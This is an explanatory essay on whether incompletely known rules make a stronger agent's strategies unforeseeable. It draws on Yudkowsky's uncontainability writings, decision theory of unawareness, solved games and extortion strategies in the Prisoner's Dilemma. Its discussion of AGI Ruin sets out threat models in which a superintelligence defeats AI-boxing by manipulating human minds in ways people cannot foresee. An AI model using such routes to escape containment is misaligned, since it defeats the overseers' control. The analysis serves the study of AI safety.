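# Incompletely known rules as a source of unforeseeable strategies

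## The claim that unknown rules make strategies unforeseeable

One argument about the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) holds that people cannot foresee what an agent more capable than themselves will do, because they do not know all the rules of the domain in which it acts. The rules of a domain determine which actions are possible and what follows from each. Examples are the rules of a game, the laws of physics and the semantics of a programming language. An agent is anything that chooses actions for their expected results, whether a program, a person or an organisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supplied most of the argument's vocabulary on Arbital, a now-closed online encyclopedia that covered mathematics and AI alignment. Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend.

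The usual illustration is an air conditioner. If asked how to cool a house, people of the 10th century would understand the problem and could offer solutions, some of them clever, such as building where the weather is cooler or running a stream through the living room. They could not propose an air conditioner or recognise one. Even an exact blueprint would give them no reason to expect cold air, because they do not know how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature, or that electricity can drive a compressor. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) places the same example in the 11th century and uses it to distinguish two conditions.

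An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain, relative to an observer, when the observer cannot consider all of the agent's possible strategies or sharply predict what it can and cannot do. For example, a strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within a game, because the novice cannot imagine everything it might play. But the same novice can easily contain the program in the wider world, knowing that it will not reach out and knock over the pieces.

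In strong cognitive uncontainability, the agent uses facts that the observer lacks, so the observer would not recognise its strategy as a solution even if they saw it in advance. The householder with the blueprint is in this position. The chess novice is better off, because he has all he needs to check a short forced checkmate once someone shows it to him with an answer to every defence.

The definitions of the strong condition differ on whose knowledge matters. Yudkowsky's version requires that the agent know something we do not. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an overview of the abilities that would make an AI system a serious concern, has a version in which "we don't know all the rules" and might not recognise the solution, but this version doesn't specify what the agent has found out. A fuller version, also from Arbital, adds that the agent must have options that reach the parts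 of the world we cannot model. One of these requirements can be met without the others. Nobody in the 10th century knew the laws of thermodynamics, and a person who guessed them would still have needed a compressor.

### Predicting a better player

An older argument for ordinary uncontainability does not depend on unknown rules. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who planned a story about the first human with amplified intelligence and once attempted a similar one. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* reproduces his account of how the editor John Campbell rejected the attempt in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that every writer who imagines a mind greater than his own meets the same obstacle.

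The version of this claim for agents is Vinge's principle. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Suppose you could predict where Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would move in any position. You could then make those moves yourself and play at least as well as Deep Blue. So if you do not play that well, you cannot predict its move in every position. Deep Blue's programmers therefore gave up the ability to foresee its moves unaided when they built a program that played better than they did.

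This argument rules out perfect prediction of a stronger player's moves, but not fairly good prediction. A club player will often guess a grandmaster's next move, especially when there is only one sensible reply. A weaker player can also list every possible move. In a position with twenty legal moves, giving each a probability of 5 per cent produces a forecast that is well calibrated but nearly useless, because the weaker player has no reliable way to tell which move is best.

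The principle still allows people to foresee the outcome of a stronger agent's strategy when they can't foresee the strategy itself. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew that it would steer towards winning positions, and the more they trusted the program, the surer they became of the result. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities that an observer assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer has the same expectations about each player's next move but expects very different results, because the observer believes that Deep Blue chooses its moves for a reason. If Deep Blue makes a move that looked unlikely, the observer should suppose that the move is better than it looked and expect to do worse than before, whereas if RandomBlue makes the same move, the observer should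 expect to win sooner.

A reader of Arbital's page on the principle objected that a person could carry out all of Deep Blue's computations on paper and so predict its moves exactly. The objection is sound for chess, and the page does speak of prediction "without machine aid". A chess player who has the rules and the program lacks only the time to work out the moves. The air conditioner is different, because a 10th-century householder could have calculated for centuries from what he believed about heat without ever deriving cold air from the blueprint.

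The principle does not extend to domains small and closed enough that people already know the best play, because a superior intelligence cannot improve on it. A perfect player of tic-tac-toe, for example, can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Uncontainability can also arise without superiority. Yudkowsky allows that an AI system could be less competent than a person overall but search a part of the solution space that people handle badly, and he thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. Surprise in such cases is evidence that the system searched in an unusual way rather than that it is more intelligent than people.

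### What makes a domain rich

Yudkowsky uses the notion of a rich domain to mark out where uncontainability should appear. He defines a domain as rich if its search space is too large and irregular for our own intelligence to find all the best strategies in it, and if its known mechanics don't let us easily place absolute bounds on what can happen or on which goals an agent can reach. A bound rules out an outcome whatever strategy anybody uses, as the conservation of energy rules out a perpetual motion machine. A domain is narrow if we can search its options exhaustively or bound them with confidence, and the standard example is formal tic-tac-toe.

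Unknown rules matter to the condition about bounds because any limit we derive from the rules we know may fail if there are others. But the condition can also hold when we know every rule. For example, nobody has proved whether White can force a win in chess, even though we know all the rules, so we don't yet have a bound on that question.

Arbital's overview of advanced agents defines a rich domain differently, without mentioning unknown rules. A domain is rich in this sense if more computing power keeps yielding improvements, large or small, on the best solution so far. The possible solutions can be pictured as a fitness landscape, where each point is a candidate solution and its height is its quality. Tic-tac-toe is not rich because a player can explore the whole landscape. A problem is also not rich if its landscape is a flat plain with a single peak that is out of computational reach.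 An example is opening a safe that has a very long random combination and no click to signal a correct digit. The search space is enormous, but the burglar cannot tell a near miss from any other wrong guess, so a far more intelligent burglar who can only try numbers may do no better than a dull one.

The definitions classify chess differently. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky imagines a universe consisting only of a chessboard and two players, with the rules of chess as its unalterable physics. He classes this "logical" chess as not rich, and real-world chess, in which a player can also bribe or drug the opponent, as rich. By the test of computing power, logical chess should be rich, since programs with more computing power have kept finding better moves. By the two-condition definition, the answer depends on which bound one wants. The rules guarantee that no piece leaves the board, but nobody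 has yet worked out from them what the result would be with best play.

Another problem is that sources join the two conditions differently. Yudkowsky's definition uses "and", while *What is Vinge's principle?*, an explanatory web page on AI safety, uses "or". The page gives geopolitics as an example of a domain that we cannot bound, and adds that any domain in which people keep discovering better strategies is necessarily rich. That would make logical chess rich without further argument. The difference matters for the claim about unknown rules because, with "or", a domain can be rich through size alone, so we can't infer from its richness whether we know all its rules.

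A reader commenting on Arbital's overview asks whether the definition of sufficiently advanced AI has to be "(1) and (2)", and expects edge cases that meet only one of the two. The first condition is that the systems are potent enough that special safety methods become relevant, and the second is that they can be decisive in large-scale events. One can fairly ask the same question about the definition of richness, though the reader was not commenting on that definition.

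Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* gives a reason for richness that also has little to do with unknown rules. It points to entanglement, meaning that most things in the real world affect many other things, so a real chess match offers ways to win that are not chess moves. The page's rule of thumb is that people should assign at least a one-in-three probability (a surviving copy prints "13", evidently a fraction that lost its bar) to a superintelligence being cognitively uncontainable if its options are more complicated than reporting what one can prove in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the usual axioms of mathematics. The page does not derive this figure, which serves as a minimum for cautious planning more than as an estimate.

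Entanglement between two things also does not mean that an agent can use one to control the other. *Logical game* uses the example of a pebble thrown on Earth, which exerts a gravitational pull on the Moon, to show that everything in the universe interacts. The working notes on Arbital's page about real-world domains use the same example and add that the pull seems not to be usefully controllable, since an AI system presumably could not isolate any effect that it could steer.

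Arbital's overview reverses the order of explanation in the claim that opened this section. That claim, as people commonly put it, starts with ignorance of the rules, which produces the unforeseeable strategy. The overview starts with the richness of the domain. It says rich domains are "more likely to have some rules or properties unknown to us" and are for that reason strongly uncontainable. "More likely" also allows for exceptions, such as a rich domain whose rules we know in full, or a poorly understood domain that contains nothing a clever agent could use.

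The same overview bases ordinary uncontainability on Vinge's principle, which holds for chess as well as for chemistry. An agent can surprise us even in a fully known domain, simply by searching better. Unknown rules therefore explain less than the popular version of the argument claims. They would explain the further possibility that we might study the agent's plan at length and still not see why it should work.

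### Later statements

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website that lists reasons to expect that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be lethal. An AGI is a system that can learn new domains as people do. In point 28, Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI system examines parts of the option space that we do not, so we cannot foresee all its options. Point 29 is about rules. An AGI's outputs take effect only through the real world, which Yudkowsky describes as huge and "not-fully-known-to-us", and he concludes that people cannot tell from examining the outputs whether the results will be good.

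Point 30 joins the two in its discussion of what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, a deed large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AGI. He argues that any such act people cannot already perform will depend on the system having figured out things about the world that we do not know, at least that a certain sequence of actions leads to the result we want. This is a very weak sense of knowing something new. A chess program that has found a forced win meets this standard without having learned any rule its opponent lacks. Point 30 therefore covers both ignorance of the rules and ignorance of their consequences, so an example of either will seem to support it.

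In point 36, Yudkowsky returns to the air conditioner example, this time imagining it shown to people in the thirteenth century. He applies the example to the human mind, which he says we understand very poorly, citing oddities such as optical illusions and hypnosis. He grants that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at logical tic-tac-toe, but in a contest over human minds he thinks we should expect to lose by "magic", a strategy that we would not understand even after seeing it. He infers that AI-boxing, which confines a system and restricts its communication with people, can work only on relatively weak AGIs.

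Point 36 is a stronger claim than anything in *Cognitive uncontainability*. The 2015 page mostly defines what it would mean for an agent to use facts that we lack, whereas Point 36 is a forecast that an agent will use them and win. The illusions and the hypnosis show that brains respond to some inputs in ways that surprise their owners. The forecast also requires that some of these responses be strong and dependable enough to decide a contest, and that the agent can learn to produce them through whatever channel it has. The essay is nevertheless more modest than its tone suggests. Yudkowsky states that none of the difficulties on his list is impossible to solve in principle, and that his subject is what people are on course to manage in time, on a first attempt that they cannot repeat. His claim therefore concerns what people don't know at a certain date, and research might reduce that ignorance.

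In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI made the wider case to general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The online companion to its sixth chapter, *We'd Lose*, lists whether the argument depends on impossible technology among the questions the chapter addresses, along with the objection that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics. That objection is the natural reply to any argument from unknown rules, and its force depends on how many of the feared outcomes the known physical limits rule out.

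### Three claims in one

These texts group three claims of different strength under the heading of unforeseeable strategies. A route here is a course of action that reaches a given goal, and an unlisted route is one that the people assessing the agent had neither written down nor considered. The house and its heat can illustrate all three claims.

- The enumeration claim: we cannot write a complete list of the agent's effective routes. A council of 10th-century builders cannot list every way to cool a house.
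- The existence claim: effective unlisted routes exist. A machine that compresses and expands a refrigerant would have cooled a 10th-century house, and it was on nobody's list.
- The discovery claim: a stronger agent will find and use such a route. One exceptionally able builder works out the refrigerant cycle, makes the parts and cools his house.

Point 28 of *AGI Ruin* is a claim about enumerating strategies, and point 36 is a claim about discovering them. The definition of strong uncontainability falls between the two, because an agent can meet it only if a route we would not recognise actually exists.

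The enumeration claim has two readings. The strict reading is that every list we could write leaves out a route that works, which implies that such a route exists. Ignorance of the rules does not establish this. It supports only the weaker reading, that we cannot write a list and know it is complete. As far as the builders could tell, their list of cooling methods might have been complete, though it turned out not to be. People who list ways to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents are in a different position, because the known rules of chemistry give them good reason to think there are none.

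Evidence for the existence claim likewise does not by itself support the discovery claim. Refrigeration was physically possible in the 10th century, but the ablest people alive then did not discover it.

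## Four ways of not knowing the rules

The builders who never thought of refrigeration were ignorant in two ways. They did not know the law behind it, and the idea of a cooling machine had not occurred to them. Two other kinds of ignorance can keep people from foreseeing a result even when they know every relevant law. They may not have worked out what the laws imply, or they may not know the facts to which the laws apply.

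- An unknown law: the economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. The bowls bred the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever. The doctors knew about the water and about the disease, but not that one helped to spread the other.
- A known law whose consequences nobody has worked out: the rules of arithmetic determine the prime factors of every whole number, but a person who sees only the product of two 300-digit primes has no practical way to recover them on an ordinary computer.
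- A known law with an unknown state or parameter: someone who drops a stone into a well may know exactly how stones fall but not how deep the well is, and so cannot tell when the splash will come.
- An action or outcome that never entered the description: Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, describe a person who contracts to have a home built and fails to foresee that city regulations forbid the driveway where he wants it. The economist Oliver Hart had reported this as his own experience.

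A person who is ignorant of a law does not know all the rules of the domain. Neither does a person whose description of the domain omits a possible action or outcome, because that description is wrong about what can happen. The missing item need not be obscure. Hart, for example, had not thought of the city's own regulations.

By contrast, a person may know the rules of arithmetic perfectly and still be unable to factor a large number. Someone who doesn't know the depth of a well lacks a fact about that well rather than a rule. Parameters can be a borderline case. Someone who knows that falling stones accelerate, but not at what rate, lacks part of the law.

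The remedies also differ. An experiment may reveal an unknown law, calculation may produce an unknown consequence, and measurement may settle a parameter, but somebody has to think of an omitted possibility or run into it before it can be added to the list.

### What a description leaves out

Every description of a domain leaves most things out, and its users must decide how to treat what is missing. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, the computer scientist Reiter (1977) distinguished two policies for programs that answer questions from stored facts. Under the closed-world assumption, a program treats a basic statement as false if it cannot prove it from the database, while under the open-world assumption it treats such a statement as unknown. A traveller who concludes that Air Canada flight 103 does not connect Vancouver with Toulouse, because no entry says that it does, is making the closed-world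 assumption.

Reiter's school example shows how the closed-world assumption reduces the number of facts that must be entered in a database. Four teachers and three students make twelve possible pairs, and the database records the four pairs in which the teacher teaches the student. If a user asks which teachers do not teach student B, the open-world answer is an empty list, because the database contains no negative facts from which to prove that a teacher does not teach B. The closed-world answer is the two teachers who are not paired with B in the database. To get that answer in an open world, users would have to enter the eight negative facts as well, and in most domains negative facts far outnumber positive ones.

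The method's drawback is that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain". Reiter thought most applications justified this assumption. It is safe for an airline's timetable, because the airline decides which flights exist. It is much less safe for a list of ways to cool a house, because the people who write the list don't control what physics permits.

Closed-world reasoning also has trouble with partial knowledge. Suppose a database records only that a burglar came in through the door or the window. The program cannot prove he used the door, so it assumes he did not. It also assumes he did not use the window, and together the two assumptions contradict the record. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent Horn database, where no entry offers a choice between positive facts.

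John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, examined the same habit in ordinary reasoning. His *Missionaries and Cannibals* discusses a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the cannibals will eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank. Saul Amarel had represented each position by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, which leaves at most 32 positions to search. McCarthy imagines a solver who instead proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When the puzzler protests that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the solver replies that it doesn't rule one out. With bridges excluded, he suggests a helicopter and then a winged horse. When the puzzler gives up and tells him the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or lack oars,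 or that a sea monster might swallow it.

The bridge and the helicopter are unlisted routes, while the leak and the sea monster are unlisted obstacles. Unlisted obstacles give rise to the qualification problem, which McCarthy identified in 1977. The problem is that nobody can write a complete list of the conditions that must hold for an action to succeed. The stock example is starting a car. A potato in the tailpipe would stop the engine, but the driver doesn't check for one before turning the key, and anyone who adds potatoes to the list can then think of another obstacle. An incomplete description can therefore omit ways for a plan to fail as well as ways for it to succeed. This is also true of a stronger agent's plans if its own description of the domain has gaps.

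McCarthy's remedy was circumscription, a formal rule for conjecturing that the only relevant objects are those whose existence follows from the stated facts and common sense. It lets a reasoner conclude that there is no bridge, but the conclusion no longer holds if somebody adds a bridge to the facts. McCarthy observed that puzzle-solvers can treat this as a rule of inference, because by convention a puzzle contains only what follows from its text and common sense. If six people faced this problem at a real riverbank, a bystander would treat the absence of a bridge only as a hypothesis.

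Some people had suggested assigning the bridge a low probability instead. McCarthy replied that we usually settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before bridges and sea monsters come to mind. Assigning a probability requires a sample space, the list of possible outcomes, and the reasoner does not yet have one that includes a bridge.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

The same limit applies to the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. In Savage's theory, a person chooses among acts, each of which has one definite consequence in each possible state of the world. The person does not know which state is true, but gives each state a probability and each consequence a value, then picks the act with the highest average value, weighted by probability. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum,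 2021) points out that this person still knows the complete list of possible states.

Savage distinguished the grand world, which includes everything that could matter to the person, from a small world, a simplified description used for one decision. For example, a traveller choosing between a train and a bus might consider only whether each will be on time. *Making decisions in large worlds* reports that Savage explained the difference with two proverbs.

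*Making decisions in large worlds* treats a world as small if it is always feasible to "look before you leap". In a large world, a person cannot decide how to handle some situations until they arise.

Savage meant his theory only for small worlds. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, quotes him calling its use elsewhere "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous", and complains that modern followers apply it everywhere. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, regards small worlds as frameworks that people construct. He treats an expected-value analysis as an argument that compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. It should be most convincing where somebody has fixed the possible outcomes in advance, as a casino does.

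The thesis *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* identifies three types of uncertainty that do not fit a small world. Under ambiguity, a person cannot settle on a single set of probabilities for the states. Under option uncertainty, the person cannot say which consequence an act would have in a given state, which is roughly the position of someone who does not know a law. Under state space uncertainty, the list of states is incomplete, so something unforeseen can happen.

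The unknown depth of a well causes no such trouble, because a person can list the possible depths and give each a probability. The same method works for an unknown law if the true law is among the candidates listed. The French doctors could have given a 5 per cent probability to the idea that standing water helps to spread yellow fever, and raised it as evidence came in. The method fails only if they never consider the idea or have ruled it out entirely.

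### Why probability does not cover unawareness

Unawareness means not having a possibility in mind at all, as opposed to being unsure of it. Probabilities over a list of states add up to 1, so none is left for a state missing from the list. The ordinary Bayesian rule deletes the states that new evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest, but it never adds a state.

Dekel and colleagues argued that the difficulty goes deeper than probabilities, and affects any standard model that represents knowledge by a list of possible states. They made three assumptions about a person who is unaware of an event:

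- She does not know that the event has happened, and does not know that she does not know it.
- She can never know that she is unaware of that particular event.
- She is also unaware of the possibility of being unaware of it.

Suppose a client is unaware of the driveway regulation. By the last assumption, she is also unaware of her unawareness. By the opening assumption, she then does not know that she does not know of her unawareness. But nobody can ever know of such unawareness, so the statement "she does not know of her unawareness" is true in every state of the model. In standard models, a person knows whatever is true in every state, so she does know that she does not know of her unawareness. This is a contradiction, so she must be aware of the regulation.

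Dekel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a variation on a Sherlock Holmes story. A human intruder would have made the dog bark, and an intruding dog would have made the cat howl. On a quiet night Holmes infers that nobody came, while Watson still considers all three cases possible. In the model, Watson does not know that a man intruded and does not know that he does not know it, so he seems unaware of the possibility. Yet he is also aware that he is unaware of a human intruder in particular. Dekel and colleagues find it plausible that Watson knows there is something he is unaware of, but unreasonable that he knows exactly what it is.

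*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes that the theorem establishes this conclusion. It distinguishes three notions of awareness, at most one of which is difficult for standard models. It is safer to conclude that standard models have trouble with unawareness as the three assumptions describe it, and perhaps not with everything people call unawareness.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) avoids the contradiction by replacing the single list of states with several lists, written in richer and poorer vocabularies. In its example, the owner of a firm is aware of a possible lawsuit but not of a possible innovation, while a potential buyer is aware of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. One list mentions both matters, one only the lawsuit, one only the innovation, and one neither. The owner reasons with the list that mentions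 only the lawsuit. Its vocabulary cannot express "there is an innovation", so that statement is neither true nor false there. The list cannot express "the owner does not know of the innovation" either, so this statement is no longer true in every state, and the owner need not know it.

Economists have proved that people who are rational, and whose rationality is common knowledge, will not trade purely on speculation if they know what they know and are never certain of falsehoods. Heifetz and colleagues show that such people may trade if some of them are unaware of something. For example, the owner of a firm may worry that it is worth less than it seems, while the buyer hopes that it is worth more. Halpern and Rêgo also studied unawareness among interacting players in a 2008 paper, which Karni and Vierø class as game-theoretic work.

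Karni and Vierø note that in both the logical models and their own, unawareness comes from a limit of language rather than of reasoning. The owner could draw every conclusion that his vocabulary allows and still not arrive at the innovation. Unawareness therefore differs from a failure to work out consequences, which more reasoning can cure. The models are limited, however, because whoever writes one must already know about both the lawsuit and the innovation to write the richest list. People assessing an agent that knows more than they do are in the position of the owner or the buyer, and nobody can give them the full list.

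### Adding a possibility to the list

Karni and Vierø ask how people should revise their beliefs when they discover a new possibility. In their model, a state specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence, as Europeans did when syphilis appeared, adds five new states, for a total of nine. Discovering a third act instead, as when Enrico Fermi produced the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, splits each of the original four states in two, for a total of eight.

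Discovering a new link between a known act and a known consequence leaves the number of states unchanged. In the model, the French doctors have a state in which the bowls spread yellow fever, but they give it a probability of zero. Bayesian updating cannot raise that probability, since zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The assumption is a little artificial, because by Karni and Vierø's own account the doctors had not conceived of the link, but it shows that a law someone has dismissed and a possibility nobody has thought of present different problems.

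Their rule for all these discoveries is called reverse Bayesianism. When a possibility joins the list, the ratios between the old probabilities survive. If the new possibility receives a probability of δ, then each old possibility keeps the same fraction of what it had:

new probability = (1 − δ) × old probability

For example, a guard might estimate which way an intruder would enter a building. He assigns probabilities of 0.6 to the front door, 0.3 to the loading bay and 0.1 to a window. He then learns of a service tunnel and assigns it 0.2, so he multiplies each earlier probability by 0.8. The table also includes two other values he might have chosen for the tunnel.

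| Way in | Before | Tunnel at 0.05 | Tunnel at 0.2 | Tunnel at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front door | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Loading bay | 0.3 | 0.285 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Window | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Tunnel | not listed | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In every column, the front door is twice as likely as the loading bay and six times as likely as the window. The rule gets its name because ordinary Bayesian updating reverses the change. If the guard later learns that the intruder did not use the tunnel, updating divides 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08 by 0.8, which restores the original figures.

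All three columns obey the rule, so the guard cannot use it to work out how much probability to give the tunnel. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory "does not predict the probability of the new events", but deny that this is a serious limitation. They argue that Bayesian theory does not explain where a person's original probabilities come from either. That is a fair defence of the rule as decision theory, but it offers little help to someone who wants to know how dangerous unlisted routes are, because that person needs to know δ.

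Chakravarty and colleagues show that if the results of different acts are independent, the rule and the probabilities of the newly discovered results together determine the revised probabilities. Whether fracking contaminates groundwater, for example, is probably independent of whether imported liquefied gas catches fire. The risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex are not independent, since both depend on how common the virus is. In either case, the missing number has to come from outside the rule.

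The ratios may also change. If the guard learns of the tunnel from a stolen set of plans that also marks the loading bay, he has reason to think the loading bay more likely relative to the front door, and must make a separate Bayesian update for that evidence. Chakravarty and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Becker and others whose results are consistent with reverse Bayesianism. They also cite a criticism by Chambers and Hayashi that the model does not yield unique predictions about people's observable choices when a new consequence appears.

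### Knowing that the list is incomplete

The guard in this example treats each list as final. He is certain there are three ways in, and after finding the tunnel he is certain there are four. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) call the decision makers in their earlier theory myopic for this reason, and extend the theory to people who expect further discoveries.

The extension adds a consequence that means "none of the above". With two acts and two known consequences, there are now nine states. Four are fully describable, and in the other five at least one act leads to something the person cannot specify. If the person discovers a third consequence, the total rises to sixteen. Nine of these are fully describable and seven are not, so the discovery increases the number of states that the person cannot fully describe.

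Their number does not determine their probability. A discovery may reduce a person's sense of ignorance, as when explorers filled in the map of the Earth and left fewer regions to find, or increase it, as when relativity and the structure of DNA opened up new questions. A guard who had reserved a probability of 0.1 for unknown ways in might lower it after finding the tunnel, or raise it if he concludes from the tunnel that his floor plans are unreliable. Records of past surprises may help him choose a figure, but the theory does not supply one.

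Karni and Vierø also restrict what such a person can bet on. The guard can bet that an intruder will use some way not on his list, because both parties could settle the bet afterwards, but he cannot bet on a particular way he is unable to describe. He can still know that his list may be incomplete and prepare for that without knowing what is missing, for example by putting an alarm on the safe as well as locks on the doors. Karni and Vierø allow that the unimagined consequences may not exist, so the guard may reserve some probability for unknown ways in even if the building has only the four entrances he already knows.

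## Games with complete rules, and the same games played in the world

A guard can never be certain that he has found every entrance to his building, but a chess player can be certain which moves are legal, because people invented the game and its rules determine every legal move. If strategies in such a game can still surprise people, then unforeseeable strategies do not require unknown rules.

### How much of each game people have worked out

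Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions, and a patient person can work out the best move in each by hand. If neither player makes a mistake, the game is a draw.

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, far too many for anyone to examine by hand. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, announced a computer proof that it too is a draw with perfect play. They distinguish three levels at which people can solve a game:

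- Ultra-weak: people know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it. In Hex, where each player tries to connect two sides of a board, the first player can always win, but nobody knows the winning strategy for large boards.
- Weak: people know the result and also a strategy that achieves it from the start of the game. This is the level the checkers proof reached.
- Strong: people know the result from every position that can arise. Awari, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, is an example.

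Some of the checkers programs started from positions with a single piece and calculated backwards until they had the value of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Others searched forward from the opening until their lines of play reached those positions. The project began in 1989, used more than 200 processors at one point, and needed roughly 10¹⁴ computations for the forward search.

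That is a small number beside 5 × 10²⁰. The programs could skip most of the game because proving that a player can at least draw requires considering every move the opponent might make, but only one good reply to each. For example, Black can open by moving from square 9 to square 13. The programs needed only one White reply that holds the draw to show that Black can't win with this move, but they had to examine all seven White replies to show that Black doesn't lose with it.

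The proof limits what any opponent can achieve, because the strategy it contains never loses. An opponent of unlimited intelligence could play lines that nobody at the University of Alberta ever thought of and would still not win. The researchers only had to show that no line gets the opponent more than a draw, which they could do without listing those lines.

Sometimes people can put a bound on the outcome of a game with hardly any search. Claude Shannon considered a version of chess in which a player may pass. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the same position, so Black has no winning move either. White can therefore at least draw, although the argument doesn't show how to play.

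Ordinary chess does not allow passing, and nobody has proved what the result would be with perfect play. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of chess positions between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰, and checkers has roughly the square root of that number. They expected Othello to be the next popular game to be solved. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) announced a computer proof that the game, which has about 10²⁸ positions, is a draw. Perfect play is known in chess only for endings with up to seven pieces, and in Go only for boards up to seven lines by seven, while the usual board is nineteen by nineteen.

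The rules of chess and Go determine the result of perfect play, just as the rules of tic-tac-toe do, but no one has calculated that result for chess or Go.

### Surprises under complete rules

The best-known surprise of this kind came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that the program's move 37 completely surprised Lee and the commentators, and that people still discuss it as an example of knowledge that only a machine had.

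A beginner could have listed move 37 as a possibility, because it placed a stone on one of the Go board's empty points. The solver of the river puzzle, by contrast, brings in McCarthy's bridge from outside the description. Lee and the commentators knew move 37 was possible but had misjudged its value. They could not have listed all the long plans that made it a good move.

Mathematics offers a similar case, because the rules of arithmetic are as fixed as those of Go. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices (square tables of numbers) uses eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For matrices of complex numbers, 49 remained the record among methods that also work on blocks until 2025, when Google DeepMind announced that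 its system AlphaEvolve had found a method with 48. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose and revise programs, and scores each attempt automatically. Anyone can check the result by multiplying out the formulas and comparing them with the definition of a matrix product.

Many able people had looked for such a method and missed it, even though finding it required no new law of arithmetic.

### Extortion in the Prisoner's Dilemma

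The Prisoner's Dilemma is tiny compared with Go or the space of possible multiplication methods, whose size might explain these surprises. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they score 3 points each, and if both defect they score 1 each. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player 0. In the iterated version they play round after round and try to earn a high average score.

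Researchers at the RAND Corporation devised the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1950. In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the iterated version, which were won by Tit for Tat, a strategy that cooperates at the start and then copies the opponent's last move. Many writers concluded that fair strategies do best. After three more decades of research on the game, Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* that one player can force an unequal split of the points, using a strategy that remembers only the previous round.

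The players are Xenia and Yusuf. Xenia cooperates with a probability that depends on the outcome of the previous round. The size of her demand is χ (chi), and φ (phi) is a second number she can set within a limited range.

| Last round | Xenia's chance of cooperating | Tit for Tat (χ = 1, φ = 1/5) | Extortion (χ = 2, φ = 1/18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 − 2φ(χ − 1) | 1 | 8/9 |
| Only Xenia cooperated | 1 − φ(4χ + 1) | 0 | 1/2 |
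| Only Yusuf cooperated | φ(χ + 4) | 1 | 1/3 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To see what the extortion strategy does, let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the shares of rounds, over a very long match, that end in each of the four ways, in the order of the table. Xenia cooperates in a share *a* + *b* of all rounds. One can also count her cooperation by looking at what she does after each outcome, which gives (8/9)*a* + (1/2)*b* + (1/3)*c*. The second count starts one round later than the first, which makes no difference over a long match, so the two are equal. Multiplying through by 18 and rearranging gives:

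6*c* = 2*a* + 9*b*

Xenia's average score is 3*a* + 5*c* + *d*, and Yusuf's is 3*a* + 5*b* + *d*. Because the four shares add up to 1, subtracting 1 point from each score leaves 2*a* − *b* + 4*c* for Xenia and 2*a* + 4*b* − *c* for Yusuf. Now take Xenia's figure and subtract twice Yusuf's. The result is 6*c* − 2*a* − 9*b*, which is zero by the equation above. Therefore:

Xenia's score − 1 = 2 × (Yusuf's score − 1)

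The derivation doesn't depend on how Yusuf plays, so Xenia always gains twice as much as he does over the 1 point per round that each would earn if both always defected. If he always defects, both end up with 1. If he tosses a coin every round, she averages about 2.47 and he averages 1.74. He does best by always cooperating, which earns him 2.25 and her 3.5. A player who only adjusts his play towards whatever scores better will therefore drift towards always cooperating, which lets her exploit him.

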